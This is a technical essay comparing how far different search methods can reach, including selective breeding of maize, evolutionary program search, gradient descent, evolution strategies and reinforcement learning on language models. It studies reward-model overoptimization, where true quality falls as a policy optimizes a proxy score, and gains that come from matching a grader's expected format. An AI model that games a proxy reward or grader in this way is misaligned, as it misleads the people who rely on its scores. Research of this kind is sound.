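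This limit is N times as high as the older ones because selection influences the choice of parents separately for each of the N offspring. Populations come near it only when selection on each gene is weak. At the other extreme, if only the carriers of one new gene variant can reproduce, the variant takes over in a single generation. The population then gains only C bits, because selection has influenced the choice of parents in the same way for all N offspring.

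Weak selection on many genes can still have a large effect. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each with a favourable variant that multiplied fitness by 1.01. The number of favourable variants settled 88 bits away from its distribution without selection. By the KL estimate, matching that would take nearly 10^27 independent draws. They began measuring after 5,000 generations, or only 200,000 individuals. Fitness was a product, as Worden says it should be, but none of its terms could be zero.

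The result also applies to evolutionary algorithms, where N is the number of candidates scored in each generation. The maximum gain is therefore proportional to the number of evaluations, whereas best-of-n gains only the logarithm of that number. Hledík and colleagues add that selecting too strongly raises the immediate gain but lowers the long-term gain, because the population loses the variety it needs for later progress.

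### A century of selecting maize

Breeders have tested cumulative selection for more than a hundred generations in a maize experiment that C. G. Hopkins began at the University of Illinois in 1896. The kernels on one ear have nearly the same composition, so the breeders could analyse a few rows of an ear and plant the rest. Smith (1908) reports in *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* that the 163 ears in the starting population ranged from 3.84% to 6.02% oil, with an average of 4.70%. The breeders started a high-oil strain from the 24 ears with the most oil, and used other ears to start strains for low oil, high protein and low protein.

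After ten generations the high-oil strain averaged 7.37% oil, well above the best ear in the starting population. By about generation 60 the average was 14.8%. At generation 100 it was 22.4% and still rising (Dudley, 2007, *From Means to QTL*).

Independent sampling could not have come close to this. The breeders usually analysed about 120 ears of each strain per generation, later 60, and planted the top fifth. Over a hundred generations, they analysed roughly 8,000 ears of the high-oil strain. The starting ears had a standard deviation of about 0.41 percentage points, so if oil content were normally distributed, the best of 8,000 of them would contain about 6.3% oil. Even keeping exactly the top fifth a hundred times, without recombination, would be equivalent to taking the best of about 10^70 draws, which would contain only about 12% oil.

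The average at generation 100 was about 43 starting standard deviations above the original average. On a normal curve this corresponds to an effective number of around 10^400, but a normal curve is not reliable that far out. A genetic estimate is smaller. Dudley reports estimates of about 69 genetic factors separating the high-oil and low-oil strains, with the favourable version at a frequency of about 0.2 in the original maize. A plant inherits two copies of each factor, so the chance of getting only favourable versions is 0.2^138, or about one in 10^96. Both figures are rough and they differ enormously, but both are far greater than 8,000.

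The breeder's equation predicted this progress poorly. Leng used data from each decade of selection to predict the next in all four strains. Only 5 of the 24 predictions were reasonably accurate, while 14 were too high and 5 too low. Strictly, the equation holds for only one generation, because selection changes both the spread and the heritability. In the high-oil strain, the measured heritability fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88, yet the gain per generation fell only from 0.22 to about 0.16 percentage points. By the equation, the spread among ears must have grown roughly fourfold.

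Extending past trends was no more reliable. After ten generations, one researcher expected all four strains to level off soon, but three kept changing. Leng did much better for high oil by separating the trait into two components, germ size and the share of oil in the germ. Leng's forecast for generation 60 was 14.9%, and the actual figure was 14.8%.

Researchers still debate why the variation lasted so long. It lasted partly because many genes were involved. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 locations in the genome contributed to the difference between the oil strains, with none contributing more than 2%. Dudley also gives weight to interactions between genes, which can make a neutral variant useful once others have become common. Hill, in *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement*, argues that small populations lose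 most of their original variation over such a period, so later gains must come increasingly from new mutations.

*Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations* notes that Chinese breeders also raised the oil content of another maize population, from 4.71% to 15.55% in only 18 cycles. But cumulative selection does not always keep working. The low-oil and low-protein strains in Illinois stopped responding after generation 76, with oil content almost at zero. Hill points out that winning times in the Kentucky Derby have barely improved since about 1950, despite intense breeding for speed, and finds no fully convincing explanation.

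### Language models as the source of variation

Some AI systems use the same loop with a language model in place of random mutation. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems and compares its own method with one of them at an equal budget. The system stores its earlier solutions, typically computer programs, with their scores. In each step it picks one, puts it into a prompt with the problem description, and asks the model for a better one. It then scores the new solution and adds it to the store. For a program that has to run fast on a graphics chip, for example, the score can be the inverse of its running time.

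Best-of-n gives the model the same prompt every time, usually without an earlier solution. State reuse starts from stored solutions instead, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that each reuse in effect adds a step to an earlier attempt. AlphaEvolve also reuses parts of the model's previous reasoning and intermediate results by adding them to the new prompt as text. Its designers wrote their own rules for mutation, crossover and measuring variety.

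A system that always edits its best stored solution may miss a different approach that would eventually do better, but one that spreads its attempts too widely never develops a promising idea fully. To balance these risks, Yuksekgonul and colleagues rate each solution by the best result its edits have produced so far and add a bonus for solutions that the search has rarely edited. They use the best result instead of the average because a search for a single record solution gains nothing from a good average.

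In AlphaEvolve, the model's weights never change, so its distribution of responses to any given prompt stays fixed. But the prompts change as the store of solutions changes, so the proposal distribution over programs can move a long way.

Suppose a record program needs ten separate improvements, and the model finds any particular one in 1% of its attempts. If each improvement raises the score on its own, they can come in any order, and the waiting times add up as they do for OneMax. With k improvements still missing, an attempt finds one about k% of the time, so a search that always builds on its latest success needs about 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or roughly 290 attempts. If the improvements are independent, a program written from scratch contains all ten with probability 10^-20. The estimate of 290 assumes that the model can make each improvement with reasonable probability when given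 a program that contains the previous ones. The search won't find an improvement that the model would never produce, unless some prompt makes it more likely.

Freezing the weights therefore does not preserve the best-of-n safety bound for finished solutions, though the bound still applies to single edits. If no prompt in the search gives a harmful edit a probability above p, the chance that one appears in n edits is at most np. This limit does not cover a program that becomes harmful only through a long series of ordinary edits.

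## Gradient descent gets a direction from every evaluation

Evolutionary search finds helpful changes by trying them and scoring the results. When the score depends smoothly on a set of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, calculus gives the best small change without any trials. The gradient is the list of the score's rates of change, one for each weight. An entry of 3 means that a tiny increase in that weight raises the score by about three times the size of the increase. Together, the entries give the direction in which the score rises fastest.

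Gradient descent takes a small step in the direction of the gradient, computes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. (It is called descent because the score in training is usually a loss, which the steps reduce.) The gradient also lets us estimate the scores of all nearby candidates, whereas a score measures only one. For a small step, the change in score is approximately the sum of each weight's change times its gradient entry.

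### Why gradients are cheap

Backpropagation computes the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each weight, in a single backward pass. Measuring it by nudging each weight in turn and scoring the network again would take seven billion extra evaluations for a model with seven billion weights. A network computes its score through a long chain of simple operations, and backpropagation works back along that chain from the score. At each operation, it multiplies the rate at which the score changes with the operation's output by the operation's own derivative. This gives the rate for the operation's inputs, which backpropagation uses at the next operation back. All the weights share the later parts of the chain, so backpropagation does the calculations for those parts once instead of repeating them for each weight.

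Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication. For each multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two of the same size, one to compute the gradient with respect to the weights and one with respect to the inputs. Computing the score and its gradient therefore takes about three times as much computation as the score alone, regardless of the number of weights. It also takes more memory, because the forward pass's intermediate results must be stored until the backward pass uses them.

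Backpropagation needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights. A pass-or-fail grade on finished text does not change smoothly, so reinforcement learning has to estimate its gradient from sampled attempts.

### Random directions in many dimensions

Suppose a search instead takes a small step in a random direction. The ratio of its gain to that of a gradient step of the same length is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

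To draw a random direction in d dimensions, one can draw d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide them by the length of the resulting arrow, which is close to √d. If the first axis points along the gradient, the cosine is the first number divided by √d. It therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest of n standard normal numbers is about √(2 ln n), as in the estimate for best-of-n, so the best of n random directions has a cosine of about

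√(2 ln n / d).

For a billion draws in a million dimensions, this ratio is √(41.4/1,000,000), or about 0.006. The best of a billion random steps gains about 0.6% as much as one gradient step, and finding it takes a billion evaluations instead of about three.

Drawing more random directions hardly helps, because the number of draws needed to find one whose cosine with the gradient step is at least c grows exponentially with d. The chance that a single draw succeeds is roughly (1 − c²)^(d/2), ignoring less important factors. The table gives the number of draws needed for a cosine of 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and yields half the gain of a gradient step.

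| Dimensions | Best cosine among a billion random directions | Average number of draws to reach a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | about 10^627 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | about 10^62,000 |

Random sampling is a fair substitute for a gradient when there are ten parameters, but it has almost no chance of matching one when there are a million, at least for steps of equal length.

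A random step can make up for its poor direction by being longer, if the sideways movement does no harm. Researchers have measured how much longer for image classifiers, where the search changes an image's pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. An attacker who follows the gradient can often change the classifier's label with a perturbation too small for people to notice. In an image with d inputs, random noise of length r moves the image only about r/√d towards the boundary between two labels, so for a linear classifier the noise has to be roughly √d times as large as the gradient-based perturbation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs, which makes the ratio about 390. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this analysis to classifiers with curved boundaries, and its bounds gave very accurate estimates for the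 leading deep networks of the time.

Fawzi and colleagues also covered cases in between, where the attacker picks the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The subspace captures about √(m/d) of the gradient's length, so the perturbation has to be √(d/m) times the minimum size. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs ten times the minimum instead of 390 times.

### The chance of drawing a trained network

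The advantage of a single step compounds over a training run. Suppose the landscape is a round bowl, the simplest case, and each gradient step halves the distance to the best point. If the starting distribution spreads its draws evenly through a ball around that point, only 1 in 2^d lands within half the radius. Each step is therefore equivalent to 2^d draws, or d bits, compared with three bits for a round of best-of-8. Ten steps in a million dimensions give an effective number of candidates of about 10^3,000,000. Real landscapes are steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Steps must be short enough for the steep directions, so progress along the flat ones can take thousands of steps.

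In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated how likely random initialization is to produce a network that behaves like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They counted two networks as behaving alike if the KL divergence between their predictions averaged less than 0.01 nats on a sample of text. The trained network's local volume is the probability that random initialization lands in the surrounding region of such networks. A network belongs to this region only if every network on the straight line between its weights and the trained weights also meets the KL threshold.

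To measure the region, Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions and measure how far they can move along each before the divergence passes 0.01 nats. In d dimensions, a region's volume is proportional to the average of the dth power of this distance. They also weight the points by how likely the initialization distribution is to produce them. For Pythia 31M, they estimate the probability at about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸), a one followed by 360 million zeros.

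The true probability may be much higher. Because of the power d, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the average. A sample of a thousand directions will almost certainly miss the ones that contribute most, so although the basic method is correct on average, it will usually give a result that is millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by sampling more often from directions to which the network is less sensitive, using information that the Adam optimizer already stores during training. Large overestimates are unlikely, but Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close the improved estimates are to the true values. The Pythia figure is equivalent to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 16 or 32 bits computers usually use to store one. Either the probability estimate is still too low,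 or many of the trained weights lie far into the tails of the initialization distribution.

The estimate also concerns the behaviour of only one particular network. Training the same model again from a different random start would give a network with about the same loss, but its predictions would differ by more than 0.01 nats, so the estimate leaves it out. The estimate also leaves out networks that behave identically but have the hidden units within a layer in a different order. A layer of 1,024 units has about 10^2,640 orderings, though counting them would barely change an estimate with 360 million zeros. Nobody knows how many different networks are equally good. Tail reach depends on the chance of drawing any of them, so 10^(3.6×10⁸) is closer to a ceiling on the effective number of candidates than to an estimate of it.

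### Which low-loss network training finds

Even if training reaches networks that random sampling never would in practice, the two methods might favour the same ones. According to the volume hypothesis, among networks that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data occupy far more of weight space than those that fail on it. Gradient descent would then find good networks mainly because they occupy so much more of that space.

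*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) tested guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. With small training sets, the resulting networks were about as accurate on new data as those trained by gradient descent. The training sets had to be small because guessing becomes impractical as examples are added. If a random network labelled each example by a coin flip, fitting 20 examples with two possible labels would take about a million draws, and fitting 1,000 would take about 10^301. Random networks tend to compute simple functions, which improves these odds on real data but does not make large training sets feasible.

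Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared gradient-based training with random sampling in more detail. They trained between ten thousand and a million networks on each of several two-class tasks, such as sorting images or film reviews, and counted how often training produced each pattern of labels on a test set. They could not randomly draw enough networks that made no training errors, so they estimated how often such networks would produce the same patterns, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The two sets of frequencies agreed closely, though the choice of optimizer and its settings made small differences. Among patterns that fitted the training data, the estimated probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and both methods usually found the most probable ones.

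Later evidence is divided. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in the experiments of Chiang and colleagues. In Peleg and Hein's own experiments, it says, guess-and-check did worse than gradient descent, most clearly with wide networks. Alexander and colleagues also proved results for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. As the network gets wider, guess-and-check becomes no better on new data than a random network that ignores the training data, while gradient descent still does well. With greater depth, however, guess-and-check improves until it is perfect.

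Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for a standard type of network. Suppose a small network can explain the data, and we draw a much larger one at random from all those that fit the training examples. The larger network's error on new data then shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, at a rate that depends partly on the size of the small network. This happens because a small network can sit inside a large one in an enormous number of ways. Madhow and Wang note that nobody could feasibly carry out this random draw.

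Larger training sets also make good networks harder to hit by chance, because the networks occupy less of weight space. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) tracked how much space different solutions occupy as the data grows. A solution found with 60 examples took up the most space when only those 60 counted, but it shrank rapidly as more examples were added. With 600 examples, the solution found with all 600 took up the most space, so the volume hypothesis can explain why more data gives better networks. On two standard image datasets, larger training sets led to smaller regions.

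None of this reduces the reach of gradient descent. The volume hypothesis concerns which low-loss network an optimizer finds. Reach concerns how rare those networks are, and the rarer they are, the more draws guess-and-check needs to find one. If the hypothesis holds, independent sampling correctly describes the kind of network that training produces, but only with an n far larger than the number of steps in any training run.

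The distinction also matters for the safety bound. Suppose harmful networks make up a trillionth of the low-loss region. If gradient descent samples that region in proportion to volume, it will produce a harmful network about once in a trillion runs, however rare low-loss networks are among random ones. But Mingard and colleagues could not have checked this for outcomes that rare, because even a million trained networks would provide little evidence about outcomes rarer than one in a million. Scherlis and Belrose think the strictest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples exactly in proportion to volume, is probably false for real networks.

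### Random changes to a pretrained model

These odds are for networks with random starting weights. They improve greatly if the draws are centred on a pretrained language model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights of such a model, scored thousands of variants on a task, kept the best 50, and let them vote on each answer. This is best-of-n search over weights, with no feedback between draws. With the same training compute, it matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, in most of the paper's tests on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

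Voting accounts for part of this. The single best variant did substantially worse than 50 variants voting together, and the usual versions of PPO and GRPO in the comparison gave only one answer. In one run on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, 2,000 random variants of a 7-billion-parameter model reached 70% accuracy with voting. PPO and GRPO reached about 79% when they also used a vote over 50 answers.

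On a set of school mathematics problems, random search gained roughly 31 percentage points, of which 19 came from putting answers in the format the grader expected and 12 came from solving problems the original model got wrong. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

Random search works here because good weights are no longer rare. Gan and Isola found that the share of random changes that improve a task score by a given margin rises steadily with model size. If one change in a hundred helps, a few hundred draws will find several, and a gradient adds little. The smallest model they tested, GPT-2, did not improve. Gains levelled off as the number of draws grew, so larger improvements may require a search that moves further from the starting weights.

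Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation for the abundance. They adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by adding one fixed vector to each layer, the same for every input. This raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while LoRA, a common fine-tuning method with far more adjustable parameters, reached 74.5%. Adding the same vector every time cannot tell the model how to handle each input differently, so most of the necessary skill must already be in the model, and training only has to get the model to use it.

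A random change can also bring out a behaviour if the region of weights that produces it is wide enough. Gröger and colleagues measured how wide these regions are for nine behaviours by stretching and rotating the trained vectors until the behaviour faded. They then searched for each behaviour with 300 random weight changes at several noise levels. The search succeeded in 17% of cases in the widest quarter of regions and in no cases in the narrowest quarter. Even around a pretrained model, random search mostly failed to find these behaviours, which training could produce.

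### Averaging random changes instead of keeping the best

Evolution strategies also test random weight changes, but they combine all the results instead of keeping only the best. In each round, the method makes N randomly changed copies of the model, scores them, and moves the original by an average of the changes, each weighted by its score minus the round's average score. Changes that scored below average therefore count negatively.

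If the score is locally linear and free of noise, this average has a cosine with the gradient of about

√(N / (N + d)).

The components along the gradient reinforce one another, while the components perpendicular to it largely cancel. In a million dimensions, a billion random directions combined this way have a cosine of 0.9995 with the gradient, whereas the best single direction among them has a cosine of 0.006. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 333,000 directions if they are combined, compared with 10^62,000 if only the best is kept. Random search therefore needs exponentially many evaluations in this setting mostly because it discards all the scores but one. Combining the scores still takes a number of evaluations proportional to the number of weights, and backpropagation removes that requirement.

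By this formula, evolution strategies should need billions of copies per round to follow the gradient of a model with billions of weights. But in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), they competed with reinforcement learning on such models using about 30 copies. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with seven billion weights and 30 copies, each update moves about 15,000 times as far perpendicular to the gradient as along it.

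The method works despite this because most sideways movement barely affects the score. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that only a few directions matter much when fine-tuning a language model, and that their number does not grow in proportion to the model's size. A long random step can then improve the score as much as a short gradient step, similar to how strong random noise can change an image's label.

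Dailey and colleagues found an even sharper contrast with best-of-n. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, eventually all 30 changed copies did worse than the original in nearly every round, yet the original kept improving. Picking the best copy in such a round would have made the model worse. In so many dimensions, random changes have nearly the same length, so all the copies lose about the same amount by moving too far, and the differences between their scores still reflect the slope. With the settings used, the averaged update is about 11 times shorter than the random changes. The loss from moving too far grows with the square of the length, so the update loses about 120 times less.

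Smaller random changes produced some copies that beat the original, but training made less progress because noise in the scores hid the differences between directions. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 changes, shrunk to the size of a normal update. This improved the model, but significantly less than following the average did. The geometry predicts this, since the average of 30 directions is about 2.7 times as well aligned with the gradient as the best one.

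The sideways movement has side effects. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks with evolution strategies and with GRPO. On Countdown, 100 rounds of evolution strategies raised accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%, and GRPO raised it to 74.5%. But evolution strategies changed the weights about 90 to 110 times as much, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's. After training on all four tasks in turn, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO.

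Researchers disagree about whether such small populations are reliable. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct method ineffective and unstable for large language models, and restricts the search to a few dimensions built from descent directions. Training from scratch is much harder for both kinds of random search. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining requires large populations, and Gan and Isola's random guesses left models without pretraining at close to zero accuracy, regardless of model size.

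## Reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward what scored well

Reinforcement learning can use a pass-or-fail grade even though backpropagation cannot differentiate it. It needs only the score and the probability that the policy gives to an output, which backpropagation can differentiate. Each update can make a success that was rare under the base model slightly more likely.

### One update

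An update for a language model might start with one prompt and eight rollouts from the current policy. Suppose two pass and six fail, for an average score of 0.25. Each rollout's advantage is its score minus this average, or +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. The update moves the weights in the direction

average of [advantage × gradient of log π(rollout)],

where π(rollout) is the probability that the policy gives to the rollout. This makes the passes likelier and the failures less likely. The next update uses fresh rollouts from the new policy.

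On average, this is the direction in which the expected score rises fastest. The expected score is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all outputs y, where π(y) is the probability that the policy produces y and r(y) is the score of y. Only π depends on the weights, and the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y). So the gradient of the expected score is the average, over outputs drawn from the policy, of r(y) times the gradient of log π(y). A batch of rollouts gives an estimate of this average, and subtracting the group's average score makes the estimate less noisy. This doesn't require the derivative of r, so the grader can be a set of tests, a person or another model.

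GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is 0.43 here, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. A real batch contains many prompts that update the same weights, so what the policy learns on one can change its behaviour on others.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. The policy then maximizes

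average score − β × KL divergence from π₀,

where π₀ is the base model's policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, call this the most common objective in training from human feedback. Its exact solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(r/β) under the base model and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to give r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and put this into the objective. For any policy π, the objective becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best policy.

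Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. Each extra point of score multiplies an output's relative probability by e^(1/β). Outputs with equal scores keep their relative proportions, as they do under best-of-n.

With a pass-or-fail score, tilting multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Longer training only brings the policy closer to the tilted optimum. For any score between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model, so the safety bound for best-of-n still holds at the optimum, with n replaced by e^(1/β).

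The bound weakens if the penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the base model. Each update then multiplies the odds of a high-scoring output, so they grow exponentially with the number of updates. If each update doubles the odds, an output with a probability of one in a billion reaches 50% after 30 updates and 99.9% after 40. Repeated best-of-2 with perfect copying also doubles the probability of a rare top output each round.

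### The push on rare successes

Plain gradient steps don't produce this steady growth. For a policy with a single adjustable number z, the logarithm of the odds of success, the gradient of the success rate p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is close to p when successes are rare. The gradient is therefore about a thousand times smaller when the success rate is one in a million than when it is one in a thousand.

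Group normalization raises the push's strength to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that this normalization gives each success a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure a weight of √(p/(1 − p)). At a success rate of 1%, a success has a weight of about 10 and a failure about 0.1.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a third option, maximizing the logarithm of the success rate p. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, which offsets the weakness of the gradient of p at low success rates. *ANCORA* (2026) does this by dividing by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts, so a single success among eight rollouts counts eight times as much as in the plain method. The gradient of log p also equals the sum, over all k, of the gradient of pass@k divided by k, so the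 objective gives some weight to successes that appear only after many attempts.

According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), the same target applies to a simple procedure that samples until it has a fixed number of correct answers and then fine-tunes the model on them. The paper adds that it is unclear why the logarithm should be used in reinforcement learning, where many different answers may count as correct.

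The table shows how long each method takes to bring the one-number policy to a 50% success rate. Times are in units of one divided by the step size and assume small steps and no sampling noise.

| Update | Push on the log-odds | Time from one in a thousand | Time from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p(1 − p) | 1,013 | 1 million |
| Group-normalized | √(p(1 − p)) | 63 | 2,000 |
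| Logarithm of the success rate | 1 − p | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Exponential tilting, moving anchor | 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

When success is a thousand times rarer, the plain method takes about a thousand times as long, group normalization takes 32 times as long, and the last two take only twice as long. These figures assume that the batches contain successes to learn from.

Group normalization also greatly loosens the cap set by a fixed anchor. Mroueh proved that if each update solves the penalized problem exactly, the new odds of success are the base model's odds multiplied by e^(1/(βs)), where s is the standard deviation of the score under the current policy. For a pass-or-fail score, s is at most 1/2, so with β = 0.1 the odds rise at least 485 million-fold, instead of 22,000-fold without normalization. Even with a strong penalty of β = 5, a base success rate of 0.1% jumps to about 35% after one update,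 then drops to about 0.15% after the next because s has grown.

Real updates fall far short of these exact solutions. Mroueh trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, for one pass through a set of school mathematics problems with β = 0.1. The average success rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. The formula predicts a success rate above 99% on any problem that the base model solves even once in a million attempts. Part of the gap arises because the model never trained on the test problems. The model barely improved on problems where it had no successes at the start, as the theory predicts.

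### Compounding within one output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Small increases in the probabilities of many tokens can therefore make a specific long output much more likely. Raising the probability of each of 100 tokens by 5% makes the whole output 131 times as likely.

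Suppose a solution needs 100 particular choices, and the base model makes each with probability 0.5. The base model produces the whole sequence with probability 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If training raises the probability of each choice to 0.99, the probability of the whole sequence rises to 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Independent sampling from the base model would need about 6 × 10²⁹ draws to have the same chance of producing the sequence at least once.

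Training can make this change with few rollouts if the score gives partial credit. If the score is the number of right choices, as in the earlier problem of counting ones, the factor e^(r/β) is a product with one term for each right choice, so tilting raises the odds of every right choice by the same factor. Doubling the odds seven times raises the probability of each right choice from 0.5 to just over 0.99.

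A batch of rollouts also provides evidence about all 100 choices at once. The correlation between any one choice and the total score is 0.1. With 1,000 rollouts, the sampling error in that correlation is about 0.03, so the update moves nearly every choice in the right direction. After seven batches, or 7,000 rollouts, the policy would average about 99 right choices, while the best of 7,000 independent draws would have about 69. An all-or-nothing score would provide no signal here, because no batch would contain a success.

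### Converting KL divergence into candidates

The formula for the tilted policy also limits how much any policy can gain at a given KL divergence. No policy can push the penalized objective above β log Z, so its average score is at most β × KL + β log Z. For a normally distributed score with mean μ and standard deviation σ, log Z equals μ/β + σ²/(2β²). The gain over μ is therefore at most

β × KL + σ²/(2β).

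This holds for every positive β, and the expression is smallest when β = σ/√(2 × KL), which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 × KL).

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses essentially the same proof. The bound depends on the base model's scores having a tail no heavier than a normal curve's.

For normally distributed scores, a divergence of 10 nats can raise the mean score by at most about 4.5 standard deviations. Best-of-60,000 sampling has about the same divergence and raises the mean by about 4.3 standard deviations, or about 96% of the maximum. Reinforcement learning therefore can't gain much more than best-of-n at the same divergence, though it can gain much less.

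If scores are roughly normal, OpenAI's 2022 figure of 60,000 candidates for reinforcement learning at about 10 nats is therefore close to an upper bound on the effective number of candidates. OpenAI warned that the same divergence can produce different amounts of improvement, and that at small divergences best-of-n improves scores more per nat than reinforcement learning does.

Gao and colleagues measured the difference in their experiments with proxy and gold reward models, using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and also for the same later decline in gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

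d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method (this β is not the penalty strength). To test the best-of-n formula, they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at up to n = 60,000.

Converting KL to n overstates the effective number of samples when some of the divergence doesn't raise the proxy score, because n grows exponentially with KL. Suppose reinforcement learning needs 40 nats to reach the proxy score that best-of-60,000 reaches with 10. The formula then gives an effective n of 6 × 10¹⁷ instead of 60,000. Comparing reinforcement learning and best-of-n at equal proxy scores avoids this error, where sampling enough candidates is feasible. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked much more alike when compared this way, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher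 gold score.

Reinforcement learning's greater advantage is that its KL divergence can grow quickly. Under best-of-n, divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. The same pattern appears in theory if the score is normally distributed and each update tilts the policy exactly, using the previous policy as its anchor. After t updates, the average score has risen by tσ²/β, the spread is unchanged, and the KL divergence is t²σ²/(2β²). This gain is the largest the bound allows at that divergence. Doubling it takes twice as many updates, whereas best-of-n has to raise the number of draws to roughly the fourth power to double its gain. The tilted policy can keep gaining at this rate only while the score's upper tail still looks normal.

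KL divergence also adds up along an output. In the example with 100 choices, each choice contributes 0.64 nats, for a total of 64. Ten nats over a 1,000-token answer is 0.01 nats per token. At the same rate, a 10,000-token rollout reaches 100 nats, which is equivalent to 7 × 10⁴³ candidates under the formula. OpenAI's figure came from tasks such as summarization, with fairly short outputs, so it's a poor guide to agents that write tens of thousands of tokens in one rollout.

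True quality also declines when training changes a policy without drawing new rollouts. Rafailov and colleagues studied direct alignment methods, which rearrange the tilting formula so that a model can learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under the weaker penalties, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a best-of-n type of formula fitted them about equally well, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence about how the optimizer works.

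### The best case for independent draws

If the quality of different outputs were truly independent, no optimizer could use what it learned about one output to find a better one. Aouad and colleagues show how well a model of this kind can describe reward optimization. In their model, every possible response has a true score drawn independently from the same normal distribution. A developer has M comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better, and looks for the best policy within a KL budget K. Only a share p of responses suits any given prompt. They proved that the gain in true score is at most

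σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

and that a suitable choice of comparisons and policy comes within a constant factor of this.

The K in this formula comes from the KL bound, and the other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has no information about the rest, so it can do no better than the best of about 2pM independent draws. Even if every response suited every prompt, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would raise this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Better search cannot overcome the limit, because it results from the limited information in the comparisons.

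To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true scores. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its comparisons of pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a fixed policy and measured the highest true score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, this peak was nearly linear in √(log M). For the smallest proxy, the linear fit had an R² of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

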